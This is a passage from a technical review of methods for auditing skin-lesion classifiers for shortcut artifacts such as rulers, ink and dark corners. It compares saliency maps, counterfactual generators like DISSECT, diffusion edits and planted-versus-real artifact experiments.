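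An artifact may not be confined to one area of the image. HAM10000 images are 600 by 450 pixels and BCN_20000 images are square, and the researchers resized them all to 224 by 224. If they did so without cropping, every lesion from HAM10000 became a quarter narrower relative to its height. A classifier could learn that distortion, but no map would show it because it affects the whole image.

The patterns were more useful for finding mistakes. Achara and colleagues estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors. This ranking helps an auditor choose which images to inspect, but it doesn't identify the artifact. The method also works only if the auditor already suspects the collection and knows where each image came from.

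The researchers set the number of patterns to eight in their main analysis, so the grouping would return eight patterns even for a model with no shortcut. Auditing a second balanced model in the same way would show how convincing such patterns look when there is little or nothing to find.

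## What do counterfactual images reveal about a planted artifact?

Counterfactual images can reveal an artifact that nobody has named, because the generator doesn't work from a list of candidates. In a test on computer-drawn skin images where surgical markings often accompanied melanoma, a method called DISSECT added markings to the images. But its developers didn't run it on a classifier that ignores markings, so these edits may reflect the generator's training images more than the classifier.

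### How a generator edits an image

DISSECT builds on Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, or EPE, which trains a generator for one particular classifier f. The generator receives an image x and a requested melanoma probability α, and returns an edited image x̄. The classifier stays fixed while training adjusts the generator to reduce four penalties:

1. The prediction penalty is −[α log f(x̄) + (1 − α) log(1 − f(x̄))]. It is smallest when the classifier gives the edited image the requested probability.
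2. The reconstruction penalty applies when the requested probability is the one the classifier already gives. The output should then match the original image pixel by pixel.
3. The cycle penalty applies when the generator edits an image and then edits it back. The result should again match the original.
4. The realism penalty comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones.

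The first penalty moves the prediction, and the other three keep the edited image realistic and close to the original.

EPE learns only one way of changing each image, which can hide a shortcut. Ghandeharioun and colleagues showed this with drawings of coloured objects and a classifier that checked whether the object was red or the floor was cyan. EPE learned to change only one of the two colours. A generator for a melanoma classifier could similarly darken the lesion every time and never add ink, even if ink would also change the prediction.

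DISSECT trains several kinds of edit at once, called concept traversals. The generator takes a number k that selects the traversal, and a second network, the disentangler, predicts k from the images before and after the edit. The penalty is −log(probability the disentangler gives to the correct k), so the generator learns to make the traversals look different from one another. With two traversals, DISSECT found both colours.

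### Five traversals on SynthDerm

In SynthDerm, the set of drawn lesions, four signs define melanoma, and surgical markings accompany it at a rate the paper doesn't give. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained DISSECT with five traversals and labelled the results "color", "diameter", "asymmetry", "border" and "surgical markings and color". That matches the four signs plus the markings, but someone auditing an unfamiliar classifier wouldn't know how many traversals to ask for.

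The study compared DISSECT with EPE and two other methods, EPE-mod and CSVAE. EPE-mod extends EPE to several traversals but has no disentangler. CSVAE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them. It reserves a separate part of the compressed representation for features related to the diagnosis.

| Method | Correlation between requested and obtained prediction | Intended melanomas that the classifier called melanoma | Edits matched to the right traversal | Accuracy on original images after training on edits |
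|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSVAE | 0.25 | 5.2% | 0% | 29.9% |
| EPE | 0.87 | 86.9% | Not applicable | 74.4% |
| EPE-mod | 0.81 | 79.5% | 0.7% | 74.3% |
| DISSECT | 0.92 | 91.1% | 74.6% | 81.0% |

DISSECT's advantage is clearest in the fourth column, which shows how well a newly trained network could identify the traversal that produced each edit. The network almost never succeeded for EPE-mod, whose traversals had become nearly identical. The last column shows whether the edited images retain enough information to train a new classifier.

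The paper describes DISSECT as the best method in every category, but EPE did better on two of the paper's own measures. EPE's images were closer to the originals on a standard realism score (23.8 compared with 27.5, where lower is better), and its edits changed less when the researchers added noise to the input. The realism score relies on a network trained on everyday photographs, so it may not suit drawn lesions. In a separate test, a network trained to tell DISSECT's images from the originals did no better than chance.

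None of these scores measures whether the edits add markings. The evidence that they do is a few example images and the name of the fifth traversal. Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't report how often the traversal adds a marking, so DISSECT has no hit rate on SynthDerm. They also didn't train a clean model, so there is no false-alarm rate either.

### Did the classifier use the markings?

The paper states that the markings affected the classifier's decisions, but it doesn't report a paired test. A classifier trained on the original SynthDerm images detected every melanoma in the test set. If some of those melanomas had no markings, the classifier must have detected them from the lesion alone, although markings could still have raised its scores.

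The correlation between requested and obtained predictions was 0.92 for the markings traversal and between 0.90 and 0.94 for the others. Similar scores are expected, because training pushes every traversal towards the requested prediction. The scores show that each edit as a whole changes the prediction as requested, but not which part of the edit is responsible.

The fifth traversal changes colour as well as adding markings. Mixed colours are a sign of melanoma in SynthDerm, so the colour change alone might change the prediction. The markings could then only distinguish this traversal from the first one, which also changes colour. The disentangler penalises traversals that look alike, and adding a marking is an easy way to make an edit recognisable even if the classifier ignores markings.

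A paired test could rule this out. Until someone runs one, DISSECT's result is best treated as an early demonstration that a generator can produce the planted artifact without explicit information about it.

### Dermatologists compare generated pairs

The best-known counterfactual audit of real skin classifiers, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), addressed part of this problem. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers, including two from smartphone apps. They found that the original EPE could change features that didn't affect the classifier, so they modified its training to prevent this. DISSECT came out before that modification.

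Each classifier had two generators, one trained on dermoscopic images and one on ordinary clinical photographs, for ten in total. From each image, a generator made one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Any change the generator makes to every image appears in both versions, so it doesn't show up as a difference when the two are compared.

Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs without knowing which image was which and described the differences in their own words. DeGrave and colleagues combined their descriptions over thousands of images. Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for every classifier, and most classifiers treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The dermatologists also noticed differences in hair, brown spots on the surrounding skin and the overall colour of the image. For one classifier, as many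 as 42% of the pairs differed in how pink the background was.

To test the colour finding without a generator, the researchers then shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. One classifier gave the pinker images lower malignancy scores and another gave them higher scores, as the generated pairs had suggested. This is strong evidence that the classifiers respond to tint, which saliency maps can't outline.

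But the audit can't show how many artifacts the method missed, because nobody planted any or knew everything the classifiers relied on. The article's account of the dermatologists' findings doesn't mention rulers or ink, although rulers are common in the ISIC 2019 images used in the audit. The classifiers may not have relied on rulers, or the generators may have failed to draw them. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that how often a difference appears depends partly on the generator, and that the audit reveals little about rare features such as coloured patches.

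False alarms are just as hard to count, because the researchers used a direct edit to test only one of the attributes the dermatologists noticed, the colour shift. They explain that existing tools couldn't reliably change most of the others one at a time.

### When the generator causes the error

Counterfactual images can fail to reveal a shortcut because the generator can't reproduce the artifact. Ink appears in only about 2.5% of ISIC 2019 images, so a generator trained on them sees few examples. The generator's resolution can also be too low to show the artifact. A ruler tick two pixels wide in a 600-pixel-wide photograph would shrink to about a fifth of a pixel in DISSECT's 64-pixel images, but a classifier that works on larger images could still use it.

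The cycle penalty may also discourage a generator from removing a ruler. Once the ruler is gone, the generator can't put it back exactly unless the edited image retains some trace of it. Screening can also remove evidence. DeGrave and colleagues discarded generated images with visible flaws, but a badly drawn ruler could look like a flaw.

A generator can also make the opposite error and add ink that the classifier ignores. If ink accompanies melanoma in the generator's training images, a melanoma with ink looks more typical than one without. EPE's discriminator evaluates each image together with the requested prediction, so it can reward the generator for adding ink to images meant to show melanoma. The classifier's prediction then shifts because of other changes in the same edit.

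*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes CycleGAN as a network that learns to turn one collection of images into another without using any particular classifier. If melanomas in its training collection often have ink, it may add ink when it turns an image of a mole into one of a melanoma. The edited image would be the same whether or not the classifier being audited relied on ink.

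In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones. That realism makes the images easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses everything that changed. A generator that accurately reproduces how often ink accompanies melanoma might even add ink more consistently than a less accurate one.

### Running the same generator on a clean model

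Researchers can check for this by producing counterfactuals for both a planted model and a clean model. The results are easy to interpret if paired tests have already shown that ink changes the planted model's predictions but barely affects the clean model's.

| Edits for the planted model | Edits for the clean model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Add ink | Rarely add ink | The generator responds to the planted model's use of ink |
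| Add ink | Add ink equally often | The generator adds ink whether or not the classifier uses it |
| Don't add ink | Don't add ink | The method misses the shortcut |

EPE and DISSECT train a separate generator for each classifier, so "the same generator" here means the same design, settings and training images. The training images must include the correlation between ink and melanoma. If the clean model's generator were trained only on ink-free images, it could not learn to draw ink, so the absence of false alarms would not be evidence that the method is reliable.

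Comparison with the clean model can't show why counterfactual images miss the ink, because a generator that is unable to draw ink adds none for either model. A third classifier, trained to detect ink instead of melanoma, would help identify the cause. If the generator can't add ink even to change the ink detector's prediction, its failure to add ink for the melanoma classifier is very weak evidence about whether that classifier relies on ink. If it can, the miss probably has another cause, such as the generator always changing the diagnosis some other way.

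No known study has planted an artifact in skin images and compared the counterfactual images for a model trained on them with those for a clean model. DISSECT's test included a planted artifact but no clean model, and DeGrave and colleagues' audit included neither.

### Newer diffusion generators

Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then generate a picture from pure noise step by step. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers* (2025) uses one model both to classify images and to generate counterfactuals. The model picks the diagnosis under which it reconstructs the image with the least error, and its counterfactual for a melanoma changes the lesion's colour and intensity. Using one model for both tasks should make the generator less likely to draw features the classifier ignores, but the method then explains only its own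 predictions. The paper suggests that the images can help identify shortcuts, but its skin example doesn't involve a known shortcut.

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, came closest to the missing control, although they studied clinical signs instead of artifacts. They trained a diffusion model with seven adjustable settings, such as pigmentation and blood vessels, on ISIC 2020 images. For each setting, they generated series of images in which only that setting rose from 0 to 1, and recorded how each classifier's score changed. The generator did not use the classifiers' predictions, so every classifier got the same images.

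To test whether counterfactual images reveal the sign a classifier has learned, Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to each detect one of four signs, using pairs of images that differed mainly in that sign. The counterfactual images revealed the right sign for all 16, while the researchers' version of TCAV identified it for 11. They had designed these classifiers after an earlier set failed the test. In that set, the training images for a rare sign called blue-whitish veil differed more in other signs than in the veil itself, so the classifier had probably learned something other than the veil. A planted artifact avoids this problem because the experimenter can add it without changing anything else.

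To measure false alarms, they trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which leave nothing consistent to learn about the disease. The rule that had accepted all 16 sign detectors would also have accepted four of these classifiers as pigmentation detectors and one as a detector of pigment network, a mesh-like pattern in the lesion. The false alarm rate for pigmentation was therefore 22%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 48%.

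These classifiers did respond to the images, but it was wrong to infer that they had been trained to detect pigmentation. Their responses to the pigmentation setting were small, averaging 0.23 standard deviations of their scores on real images, compared with 1.01 for the main group of melanoma classifiers. The researchers could separate the sign detectors from the shuffled-label classifiers much better when they compared the size of the response, and not just which setting ranked first. They chose that comparison after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new classifiers.

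Changing one feature at a time in these images is also hard. Raising the pigmentation setting increased pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and blue-whitish veil by 7.2, according to a separate network that scored the images. An "ink" setting could similarly darken the lesion, which would make a classifier that responds to pigment seem to respond to ink.

In an early test, about 80% of the generated images also had average colours outside the range that covers 99% of real images. A correction reduced this to between 7% and 13%. Changing only the intended colour shifted the melanoma classifiers' scores, so uncorrected colours could have produced score changes that looked like responses to a clinical sign.

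This generator has no setting for rulers or ink, so it can't search for them. DISSECT can find an artifact without such a setting. Its code and the SynthDerm images are public. Researchers could redraw SynthDerm with markings equally common on benign lesions and melanomas, train a control classifier on the new images, and confirm with a paired test that markings don't affect its output. They could then train DISSECT for the control classifier on the original images and count how often DISSECT's edits still add a marking.

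## Do results on planted artifacts hold for real rulers, ink and patches?

Nobody knows yet, because no known study has scored several explanation methods on planted artifacts in skin images and then tested the same methods on real ones. There is good reason to expect the scores to change. In a study of dark corners, just softening the edge of the artificial corners in the training images reversed a network's response to real corners.

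### What comes with a real artifact

Huang and colleagues' dot always has the same colour and shape, but Wegley and colleagues describe real ink as red, blue, purple, green or black, and as lying on the skin, on hair or on the lesion itself. A network may need several features to detect all of these, so a method that looks for a single neuron or direction could find only part of the shortcut. DDxBasis put most of the green dot's evidence on one end of one axis, but red and blue ink might end up on different axes. Similarly, a concept vector fitted to examples of blue ink may give a low score to a classifier that relies on purple ink.

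When ink lies on the lesion and a saliency map highlights that area, the classifier could be using the ink or the pigment under it. A score based on the ink's mask counts all of the highlight as ink, which can produce false alarms. A dermatologist looking at the same map may instead conclude that the classifier is sensibly focusing on the lesion. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Su-In Lee, who worked on DeGrave's audit, says that saliency maps are good at finding the important region, but that dermatology is different because its attributes may overlap.

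Real artifacts also occur together. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) labelled 20,211 dermoscopic images for seven kinds of artifact. Among the 19,000 from ISIC 2019, 56.8% show hair, 37.2% gel bubbles, 32.7% dark corners and 20.3% rulers. Even if hair and rulers were independent, 11.5% of the images would have both. If rulers tend to accompany bubbles and a classifier relies on rulers, a linear probe or a signal CAV may falsely flag bubbles too. A single dot pasted at random can't cause this error, but Rane and colleagues' timestamp could, because it appeared only in images with a lens.

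The link between real artifacts and the camera or clinic is probably the hardest feature to imitate with planted ones. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues found dark corners in 92.0% of the images in PH2, a collection from one Portuguese hospital, but in only 1.7% of those in Derm7pt. In an equal mix of the two, about 98% of the images with dark corners would come from PH2. A classifier could recognise PH2 images by their colour or sharpness and ignore the corners, and a concept method might still report that it relies on dark corners. Similarly, rulers tend to appear beside worrying lesions, so a high score for "ruler" may only mean that the classifier recognises such lesions.

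Some of the differences could help a method, though. A vision-language model was probably trained on many images of rulers, so a search for "ruler" may work better than a search for an arbitrary pasted mark. Concept methods would also have thousands of images of real rulers to learn from, whereas Rane and colleagues' smallest set of lens images had about 44.

### Exact control or realism?

The main argument for a simple mark is that the experimenter knows exactly which pixels changed, so if the prediction changes too, the mark caused it. This is less certain with generated artifacts. Sun, Jiang and colleagues, in *Context-Preserving Dermoscopic Editing*, warn that generic editing methods often change the whole image or the tissue around the edit, which risks altering diagnostic cues. If adding a ruler also darkens the lesion slightly, a paired test will count the effect of the darker lesion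 as reliance on the ruler. Experimenters can prevent most of this by copying only the ruler's pixels into the original photograph, but that may leave a visible seam. Simple marks also take little computation to add, which matters because estimating error rates requires training dozens of models.

Realistic marks look more like what an auditor will encounter, and they also affect what the network learns. A network trained on sharp-edged marks may learn to detect the sharp edge, which a real artifact may not have.

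### Hard and soft dark corners

Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, compared real dark corners with two artificial kinds. They trained three copies of the Inception-ResNet-v2 network to separate melanomas from other lesions, using the same 6,126 training and validation images, none of which had natural dark corners. They left the images unaltered for the first copy, added hard-edged black corners for the second, and added corners that blend gradually into the skin for the third. Both melanomas and other lesions received corners, so the corners weren't a planted shortcut.

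They then tested the networks on 4,124 images with real dark corners, half of them melanomas. They also removed the corners with two inpainting methods, Navier–Stokes and Telea, and ran the networks again. The table gives results for the 846 images with large corners. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Navier–Stokes and the second is for Telea.

| Corners in training | Melanomas detected, real corners present | Melanomas detected, corners removed | Other lesions correctly classified, real corners present | Other lesions correctly classified, corners removed |
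|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81%, 72% | 1% | 43%, 50% |
| Hard-edged | 96% | 73%, 65% | 13% | 56%, 62% |
| Soft-edged | 39% | 60%, 49% | 80% | 58%, 70% |

The network trained without corners classified almost every lesion as melanoma when the image had a large corner, another case of a clean model reacting to an artifact absent from its training data. Pewton and colleagues cite a milder effect that Sies and colleagues found in a commercial classifier. Small and medium corners hardly affected that classifier, but large ones made it misclassify more benign lesions as malignant.

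Training with hard-edged corners barely changed how the network responded to real ones. Removing the real corners lowered the share of lesions it classified as melanoma by 33 or 40 percentage points, depending on the inpainting method, compared with 30 or 38 for the network trained without corners. For the network trained with soft-edged corners, removal raised that share by about 10 or 22 points, so real corners had made it less likely to predict melanoma. Each network comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on any result that depends on a crude imitation of a dark corner.

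Pewton and colleagues also scored an explanation method, Grad-CAM. They computed Grad-CAM maps for all the test images and subtracted the maps' average brightness over the dark corners from their average brightness over the rest of the image, where the lesion is. A negative result means the map is brighter over the corners. On large corners, the difference was −48 for the network trained without corners, +24 for the one trained with hard-edged corners and +9 for the one trained with soft-edged corners.

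Grad-CAM correctly highlighted dark corners for the network trained without them. It seems to have missed their effect on the network trained with hard-edged corners. A reader of the maps would conclude that this network had learned to ignore dark corners, but removing them changed its predictions about as much as the other network's.

Inpainting could be partly responsible, because it replaces a large area with invented skin. The study didn't control for this by inpainting the same area in images without corners. But the results on unedited images point the same way. The network trained with hard-edged corners correctly classified 33% of the other lesions when the corners were small and 13% when they were large. The two groups contain different lesions, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

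Some maps may also have highlighted corners that the network didn't use. With small corners, the maps for the network trained without corners were about as bright over the corners as over the rest of the image. Yet removing the corners changed the network's detection rate by at most one point and its rate for other lesions by two. These totals could hide changes on individual images, so only an image-by-image comparison would settle whether the network used the corners.

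Pewton and colleagues set no threshold for what counts as a detection, so their study gives neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. They report that their brightness scores correlate well with measures such as accuracy, but part of their argument uses a result from the wrong network. They pair the strong focus on corners in the network trained without corners with a melanoma detection rate of 39%, which came from the network trained with soft-edged corners.

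When they raised the contrast, they also found that many of the real corners contained faint patterns spreading outward from the edge of the lens, which neither imitation includes. They think these patterns come from the dermatoscope's lights. If so, the dark area may carry information about the device that took the picture. A plain black border can't test whether an explanation method would reveal that a classifier uses that information.

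### Adding more realistic marks

In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) used a diffusion model to insert isolated artifacts into images to create controlled pairs. They studied ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2, and found that classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to the other artifacts.

This experiment measures only how classifiers respond, but its pairs could provide the independent measure of reliance needed to score explanation methods. Sensitivity to an added ruler doesn't prove that a classifier has learned a shortcut. For example, Gómez-Martínez and colleagues report that PH2 has no rulers or patches, so a classifier trained only on PH2 can't have learned to associate them with a diagnosis.

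Jin and Ghassemi also found that melanoma prediction depends on low-frequency features, which are broad areas of colour and shade. An ink stain or a coloured patch changes these features more than a ruler's thin ticks do. This is another reason not to assume that a method's score on a dot will hold for a ruler.

In *OASIS*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration present a program that builds a small block of skin in three dimensions. It places a ruler, a coloured patch or a dark frame in the scene before rendering the image, so the same light falls on the object and the skin. It can also add hair and blood vessels, but not ink. They generated 48,642 images, with and without artifacts, and exact masks for most of the artifacts.

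The simulated lesions don't represent any particular disease, so they can't be used to train a melanoma classifier. Sizikova and colleagues used the images only to test methods for outlining lesions and didn't score any explanation method. The simulation program keeps rulers and patches near the edge of the image and away from the lesion, so the images lack the overlap with the lesion that makes real ink difficult.

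The program adds rulers, patches and frames only when the lesion is small, so a ruler predicts a small lesion in the full collection. A concept method tested on these images could therefore report "ruler" for a network that uses only lesion size. Comparing each image with its artifact-free counterpart avoids this problem.

The image editor that Sizikova and colleagues trained on these pairs may be more useful for testing explanations. It adds artifacts to real ISIC photographs, which do have diagnoses, so experimenters could use it to plant realistic rulers at a chosen rate. In the published examples, it removes frames and hair well but has difficulty with real rulers and patches. Those examples don't show how often it succeeds.

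### Realistic rates from real labels

DermArtifactDB can tell experimenters how often to plant each artifact, and with which others. It supplies only labels, and Gómez-Martínez and colleagues scored no explanation method on the images. They publish the share of images that contain each pair of artifacts. If Cₐ and C_b are the shares of images with artifacts a and b, and Cₐb is the share with both, the correlation between the two is

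r = (Cₐb − CₐC_b) / √[Cₐ(1 − Cₐ) × C_b(1 − C_b)].

An experimenter could paste rulers and bubbles at this correlation instead of independently. They can also match the labels to diagnoses by filename to get separate rates for melanomas and other lesions.

Artifacts planted at realistic rates would be a much subtler shortcut than those in existing experiments. If 20.3% of images have a ruler, 17.9% are melanomas, and the correlation between the two is 0.18, as Rane and colleagues found for the rulers they labelled, then rulers would appear beside about 36% of melanomas and 17% of other lesions. An image with a ruler would have a 32% chance of being a melanoma, compared with 14% for an image without one. In Rane and colleagues' experiment, every image with a planted lens was a melanoma.

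The label "ruler" covers anything from a single visible tick to a full ruler. This probably helps explain why Gómez-Martínez and colleagues count about 3,860 rulers in 19,000 images, while Wegley and colleagues count 3,445 in 25,331. An experimenter who pasted a full ruler into 20% of images would match the rate in the first count but exaggerate how visible real rulers are.

The labels come from two automated detectors, and two people reviewed the cases where the detectors disagreed. Before discussing their decisions, the reviewers agreed almost perfectly on patches and rulers (kappas of 1.00 and 0.98) but less on gel borders (0.69). They also checked a sample of ISIC labels on which the detectors had agreed and corrected 2.8% of them.

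Gómez-Martínez and colleagues list the blue-white veil, a sign of melanoma, among the things most easily confused with ink. If the ink examples include images with a veil, a concept method could wrongly indicate that a classifier relies on ink when it correctly uses the veil. They corrected few ink labels in the sample, but anyone fitting an ink vector should still check the examples.

### Testing whether the rankings transfer

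A direct test would compare how well methods do on planted artifacts with how well they do on real ones:

1. Rank the explanation methods by how well they separate classifiers that rely on a planted artifact from those that don't, and fix all their settings.
2. Run the methods on classifiers trained on unaltered images and record each method's score for rulers, ink, patches and dark corners.
3. Remove each real artifact from test images and measure how much the predictions change. The artifact passes if removing it has a clearly larger effect than inpainting an equally large area elsewhere.
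4. Rank the methods again, by how well their scores predict which artifacts pass for which classifiers, and compare the two rankings.

The classifiers need to differ in which artifacts they use, or the third step will give nearly the same result for all of them. Researchers could train them on selections of images with different biases, as Bissoto and colleagues did for their trap sets.

Removing an artifact from an image requires a mask, and DermArtifactDB has none. Wegley and colleagues drew masks for ink and dark corners by hand, but they put hair and rulers in the same mask, so using it to remove a ruler would also remove any hair. Combining the two resources could solve this, because the hair-and-ruler mask should cover only the ruler in images that DermArtifactDB labels as having a ruler but no hair. Around 1,670 of the ISIC images would qualify if hair and rulers were independent.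 Wegley and colleagues don't provide masks for patches, so experimenters would have to make their own, as Nauta and colleagues did.

Removal also becomes less accurate as the artifact gets larger. Sizikova and colleagues could measure this because they had the true image without the artifact. With Telea's method, the typical error was about 6 brightness levels out of 255 for tiny dark corners and 9 for medium ones, judging from their figures. Some of that increase may be due to the larger area to fill. Ink on a lesion is even harder to remove accurately, because it hides the pigment that the inpainting program has to reconstruct.

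Ink can be tested without inpainting. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) reports that the images from Winkler and colleagues' experiment include real pairs of photographs, taken before and after someone drew on the skin, as well as lesions with ink added electronically. Comparing the two kinds of ink would also show whether classifiers and explanation methods respond to pasted ink as they do to real ink, although the set has only 130 lesions. The same comparison isn't possible for rulers, because all the rulers in the set were added electronically.

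Researchers need to rank enough methods that two rankings are unlikely to match by chance. Three methods would end up in the same order one time in six. With five, the chance is 1 in 120 for an identical order, and about 4% for an order that is identical or has one neighbouring pair swapped. Researchers should also compare the rankings separately for each artifact, since a ranking based on pasted dots may hold for coloured patches but not for rulers.
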